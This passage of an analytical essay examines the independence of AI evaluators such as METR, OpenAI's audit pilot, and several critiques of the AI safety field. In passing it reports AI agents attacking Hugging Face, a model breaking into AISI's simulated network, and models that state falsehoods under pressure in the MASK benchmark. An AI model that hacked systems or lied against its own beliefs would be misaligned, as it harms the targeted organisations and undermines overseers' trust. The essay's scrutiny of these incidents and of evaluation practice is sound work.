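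All three have since criticised the November pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He said "Nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access.

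Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have enforced a genuine confidentiality rule against the researchers and still have given evaluators too little access. The researchers have reason to think badly of an employer that dismissed them, but their description of the pilot is consistent with the pilot's published terms. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared and what permission they had.

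The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them which records to ask for and which official answers are misleading. Someone who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration will probably say less. The signatories of the open letter asked for candid conversations with staff, but the protection against retaliation they requested covers only the evaluators. It should also cover the employees who talk to them.

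### METR's ties to the companies

Critics have questioned METR's independence in particular. They include SE Gyges (in the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), the New York Post, Kevin Bass and David Sacks. Some of the ties they cite are well documented, but it is much less clear that these ties have affected METR's findings.

Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI. METR belongs to a field that effective altruists have done much to fund and staff. Anthropic invited METR in, decided what it could see and had the final say on which evidence it could publish. The companies also give METR free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis in the Anthropic assessment. KSL notes that METR also uses company tokens for its research and engineering, so it benefits from them beyond the assessments.

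METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have provided METR with access and tokens, and says that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. METR relies on donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. These rules remove the most direct financial pressure, but METR still depends on access, because an evaluator that a company stops inviting loses most of what makes its reports valuable. That gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, regardless of where its staff used to work or who their friends are.

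METR's reports on Anthropic suggest that this has not made it timid. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research, and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". The reviewers criticised the company's overall argument and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. In November METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, and stated the extent of the redactions at the top of its own report. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company could have left much of this out.

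A more sceptical reading is that alarming findings suit Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported, and investors might be pleased that the company's research had doubled in speed. Amodei had also been warning that AI was speeding up its own development. By this reasoning, a finding that the danger is greater than the company admitted does not show that METR is independent.

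That argument is hard to test because both mild and severe findings count against METR. It also needs evidence that METR favoured the alarming answer, and METR's surprise at the result suggests it did not. The critics have a stronger case if they claim only that METR is a weak check. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, within limits that Anthropic sets, but it cannot make Anthropic change anything.

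### What would make an evaluator independent

METR relies on donations instead of money from the companies it evaluates, but this leaves it dependent on donors, who may lose interest or have views of their own. A levy on all the large developers would be a steadier source of funding, provided an outside body collected it and assigned evaluators to companies. No company could then cut off an evaluator for criticising it. One American bank regulator gets most of its money from charges on the banks it supervises.

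A levy and a right of entry both require legislation. The White House accord provides neither, and Altman's pledge shows how much a voluntary promise can shrink between the announcement and the contract. Fathom's proposal that governments license independent checkers would help if companies also had to admit them and could not choose the most lenient one.

The right to publish is harder to write into a rule. Under the open letter's conditions, Anthropic could probably still have made many of its redactions by describing them as protecting intellectual property or public safety. The main differences would be a time limit and direct access to the board for METR. The public still would not know whether the redactions were justified. A third party bound by confidentiality, such as a regulator or a second evaluator, could read the redacted and unredacted versions and report whether they were,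 without revealing the secrets.

Recusal would deal with personal ties. Someone who recently worked for a company, holds its shares or has a close relative there should not assess it. Applying this rule strictly would worsen evaluators' existing staff shortage, because many of the people who understand how companies train these models learned it by working at one. Evaluators could reduce this problem by assigning former OpenAI employees to assess Anthropic and vice versa, and by listing in each report who worked on it, their past employers and the companies whose shares they hold.

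## How critics describe the field as a whole

Some critics think the whole field works on the wrong problem, serves the wrong people or misunderstands the technology. Recusal would not satisfy them, though it might satisfy critics who worry about one evaluator's ties to one company. They sum up the field in a phrase, such as "a distraction" or "marketing", and seldom dispute a particular test. Most of these phrases contain a factual claim that evidence can support or weaken.

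### A distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest version of this charge. They coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their argument that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in eugenics. They argue that both the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction come from these movements.

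An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether the danger it describes is real. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, but his correlation coefficient is still valid. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which concerns engineering. According to Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they think nobody can build a "safe" system whose uses are undefined, and they want developers to make systems with a clear scope instead. Evaluators' experience supports this, since a test of hacking or virology covers only a small part of what a general-purpose model may do.

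In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise utopia and people who predict doom are alike, because both tell the public that AI is immensely powerful. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance or AI in war, where such systems already help to kill people. She also includes hacking incidents among the less comfortable topics, though METR and AISI spent much of 2026 investigating those incidents.

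All these critics assume that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about discrimination and misinformation or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that this is evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

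*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that talk of extinction had displaced other concerns among politicians and companies. It cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist, for instance over whether to spend effort on cleaning biased training data. One of the seven philosophers who wrote the paper works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Some of the evidence comes from a 2023 post on effective altruism's own forum, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms*, but the laws cited are public and anyone can check them.

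The best data on researchers' attention come from *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of the institute Data & Society. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0% of the total. Their share fell only at the general machine-learning and language conferences, to 4.2%.

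Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, which class most work on bias as ethics and do not count a mention of catastrophic risk as social harm. The findings on race depend less on these definitions. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Several studies had found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English, but these studies were framed and published as ethics, so people who build safeguards may never read about those harms.

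Silva's count also shows that little conference research deals with catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72%. Evaluators such as METR and AISI mostly publish on their own websites, so the count leaves out much of their work. Still, fear of extinction is very unlikely to have crowded out other subjects at these conferences, because so few of the papers deal with it.

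*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. The fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. A lack of joint papers doesn't show that one field takes money from the other.

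The distraction charge is strongest against institutions with a fixed remit. The British government chose to make AISI a security institute, and few frontier safety policies have a trigger for discrimination, although Silva found exceptions at Nvidia and Cohere. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want "AI safety" to cover any work that prevents harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. Adopting their definition would end much of the argument over words, but governments and donors would still have to decide how to divide the money.

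### A closed community

Effective altruism began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, where donors could estimate how much good each dollar did. Some members then argued that preventing human extinction would do more good, because it would protect everyone who might live later. They took an interest in AI long before most universities or governments did. As a result, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says, effective altruists account for a small part of the world's spending on global health but dominate the funding of AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

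*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how this community reproduces itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe a typical path, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to the same network, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members now work throughout companies, universities and policy institutes, so the community's beliefs shape public debate.

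Personal ties make the field look even more close-knit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation that became Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of, now sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones reports that he is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR.

When critics call the field "a closed community", their factual claim is that closeness makes the research worse. Transformer gives several reasons to believe this. Researchers often skip academic review and post their work on LessWrong, a forum popular with the community, or on the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members need the trust of existing ones. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, a common answer was that they already worked with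 everyone they wanted to talk to. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering methods that others published years ago.

Members reply that they cannot wait for journals. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Academic review in computer science also works badly, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. These problems explain why people avoid academic review, but a forum whose readers share the author's assumptions is a poor replacement.

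The community has become less closed than its critics suggest. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that collected data on the field, government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023, and investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. A leading training programme for new researchers received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier. Some of the harshest criticism of scheming research came from AISI staff. Navaie found no independent verification in any of ten alignment papers, but nine of them met the basic standard of discussing their limits openly, which a sect would not do.

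Shared beliefs probably affect which questions people ask and which results they find striking, but they have much less effect on a result that anyone can reproduce. The charge therefore matters most for work that outsiders cannot check, such as a redacted report or a selection of transcripts.

### Doomers seeking control

Critics on the American right accept that the community is powerful and accuse it of wanting more power. David Sacks calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The political newsletter Dossier says Amodei's proposals would create a cartel by protecting the leading companies from smaller rivals that could not afford to comply. It reports that Vice President JD Vance compared the campaign for regulation to a Trojan horse, and that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, blamed effective altruism by name. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies*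 (2026) relies almost entirely on lists of who knows whom.

This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. The evidence for it is mixed. If it is right, the leading companies should push for strict rules, and the nonprofits should help them. But when California considered SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while a political group linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed.

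The ladder argument also depends on what a rule covers. State laws that apply only above 10^26 FLOP don't affect small developers, at least until such training runs become cheap. A ban on open-weight frontier models would hurt many more of the leading companies' rivals. Dossier notes that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce have warned Congress against blanket restrictions on these models. These companies also have commercial interests. So does Nvidia, whose chief executive calls the warnings about AI risk "made up", because it sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down.

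The nonprofits have often acted against the companies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, the witnesses included METR president Chris Painter, Hobbhahn and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Thezvi relays one observer's impression that every senator there wanted much tougher liability for developers, which would be a surprising result if the campaign were meant to protect those developers. As far as thezvi could see, no one in the safety community objected when the Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

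"Capture" better describes what the companies offer in place of law. They were promising to set the terms of their own audits and to choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the American testing centre who now works at Transluce, observed that they were not asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Many nonprofits want someone other than the companies to make these decisions about audits, though some also gain work and status from the arrangement.

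The charge also has some force because Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. Organisations that take his money should disclose it when they comment on rules that could help or hurt the company, though his investment is not evidence for or against those rules.

### A way to sell products and shares

More kinds of critics describe the field as "marketing" than as anything else. A company that says its product could endanger humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that warnings help leading companies pose as the safest bet before they sell shares to the public. He called the strategy "genius" and expected all the companies to make a lot of money. Transformer describes a related tactic, in which executives warn of catastrophe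 and then present themselves as the good people who must build the technology before somebody worse does.

Thezvi answers that companies running such a campaign would not discourage their staff from joining in. Palisade Research published interviews about extinction risk with people from the leading companies, most of them former employees. Thezvi attributes this to cultural pressure at the companies and sometimes to a lack of permission to speak. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's review process set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Swoboda and colleagues add that whistleblowers complained in 2024 about OpenAI agreements that restricted what staff could tell regulators.

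Resignations are harder still to explain as advertising. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public call for a pause, which gave the subject far more publicity than either company's essays had. Robert O'Callahan then left Google, where he had been working on faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought progress was already too fast. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used the moment to advertise their own caution, but that doesn't show that they invented the warning.

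OpenAI has also pointed to its pause in training its most advanced models. Pausing costs money and gives competitors time to catch up, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay. But outsiders cannot tell how much this pause cost, and it followed security failures that OpenAI might have had to fix anyway.

The warnings seem to have failed to please the public. Thezvi cites polls in which AI chief executives were less popular than politicians and nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Investors may react differently, and Rolfes is talking mainly about them. Marketing could therefore explain why an executive issues a warning in a particular week. It cannot explain why a professor, a nonprofit or an employee who has just given up a salary says the same thing, and it has no bearing on whether GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network.

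### Mistaken about the technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address the subject itself rather than anyone's motives. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Invention can be quick while the other two remain slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

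This leads them to prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage no matter who has the technology, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They give the example of an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive message cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so spam filters and careful login systems offer better protection than a refusal by the model. By this reasoning, testing a model on its own can never establish that it is safe, because the harm depends on where and how people use it.

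Some critics make a related argument that the serious dangers come from ordinary human failings, such as believing the hype or giving an unreliable system control of something important. Swoboda and colleagues think there is an important truth in this, but they object to the conclusion that nobody needs to study more extreme scenarios. They argue that society can work on both, and that it may have to study the extreme cases to learn which failings matter most.

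Some recent evidence favours the sceptics. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small rise in its models' rate of progress, even though many of its staff were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. This much smaller figure is a reason to doubt that the doubling METR found at Anthropic is the start of a runaway process. The gains of recent years also came with huge increases in spending that may not continue.

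Slow adoption offers less protection inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased prototype, so the attack did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting it. Software also spreads faster than electric motors did, although organisations may still take years to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is therefore more convincing about jobs and the economy than about accidents during development.

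Critics who prefer resilience can still support evaluations. Britain's NCSC urged faster repairs, which are a form of resilience, partly because of AISI's tests. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, and Narayanan signed the open letter on embedded evaluators. The disagreement is about licences, bans and limits on open models, which can do lasting damage to competition if the feared danger never arrives.

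### Helping the companies

Critics who want development stopped have a nearly opposite complaint. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. El Louadi's critical reassessment, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), breaks the case into three steps: AI improves itself rapidly, it becomes far more capable than people, and its goals are lethally wrong.

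Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get only one attempt, and they consider this the decisive problem. Developers can test a system while it is too weak to escape, but in their view those tests can't reproduce the situation of a system strong enough to succeed. They want an international halt, with monitoring required for anyone who owns more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. People who accept this argument will see little value in better evaluations. Doubting any of its three links gives a person less reason to support such a drastic measure, and evaluations are among the few ways to gather evidence about the first two.

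Some campaigners for a ban go further and argue that evaluators do harm. Apollo's published account of how its work would reduce risk assumes that regulations demand external audits and require action after a worrying result. The campaigners reply that no such rules exist, and that evaluators have drawn money and talented people away from the effort to pass them. They also object that AI companies may continue until somebody shows that their models are dangerous, when they should have to show that the models are safe, as drug manufacturers do with their products. Their last objection is that evaluators need the companies' permission to work, and that a company can name them in a system card as if they had approved the model. AISI says that it does not designate any system as "safe", but few customers will read this disclaimer.

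Defenders point to laws in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and say that evaluators helped bring about some of them. None of these laws yet makes an outside evaluation compulsory, so the campaigners are right on that narrower point. The defenders' stronger argument is that legislators can more easily require a test that already exists. American drug law developed this way. Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that new drugs work until 1962, after a disaster had caused public outrage and decades of weaker rules had built up an agency able to judge the evidence.

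It is hard to tell whether evaluations delay regulation, because nobody can observe a 2026 without them. The Hugging Face investigation suggests they can hasten it. METR and Redwood gave politicians a detailed account of the attack, and senators came to the hearing on rogue AI already familiar with it. Kokotajlo fears that the companies' talk of voluntary audits will now "dissipate and redirect" the political will that has built up. He objects to how companies use evaluators, and the remedy would be compulsory audits.

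### When a safety score measures ability

A company can also gain credit for safety if the tests mostly measure general ability. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how closely safety benchmarks track that ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated its correlation with each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as the capability score. Many benchmarks came close to this, including a popular test of truthfulness, but others, such as tests of resistance to jailbreaks, did not.

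A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that knows more may well make fewer false statements. But companies would have made that improvement anyway in pursuit of better products, so they should not present it as a result of safety research. The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, works in the field himself, as director of the Center for AI Safety.

In 2025 several of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that the older kind of test would have hidden. The critique applies to behavioural tests and to any company that cites a rising benchmark score as proof that its model has become safer. It applies less to capability evaluations, which are supposed to track ability.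 METR's time horizon, for example, should rise as models improve.

### Descriptions that cannot all be true

Several of these accounts contradict each other. Dossier describes effective altruists as would-be gatekeepers who want to slow AI down and control it, while Gebru and Torres describe them as part of the movement that set out to build it. Both views have some support, because some effective altruists founded or joined AI companies and others campaign to slow those companies down. But the field cannot be both a front for the companies and a plot to take control of them. Critics also disagree about evaluators. Sacks thinks they spread needless panic, while campaigners for a ban think they lull the public into complacency. Both can be right only if evaluators have these effects on different audiences.

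Critics sometimes share a remedy even when they disagree about the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who does not fear an AI takeover, has said the way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" is simply not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues quote this as an argument against worrying. Yudkowsky and Soares also want no one to build one, and differ from Pinker mainly in doubting that companies will refrain unless forced to.

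The accusations of "marketing" and "doomers seeking control", and much of the accusation of "a closed community", are about why people say things. They can justify a demand to see the data or to have someone else repeat a test, but they can't show that a result is wrong. A donor's investment in Anthropic does not change how many novices completed the laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial, and a researcher's marriage does not alter the Hugging Face transcripts. Critics who raise distraction, slow adoption or safetywashing are making predictions about attention, the economy or test scores, which can be checked without knowing anyone's motives.
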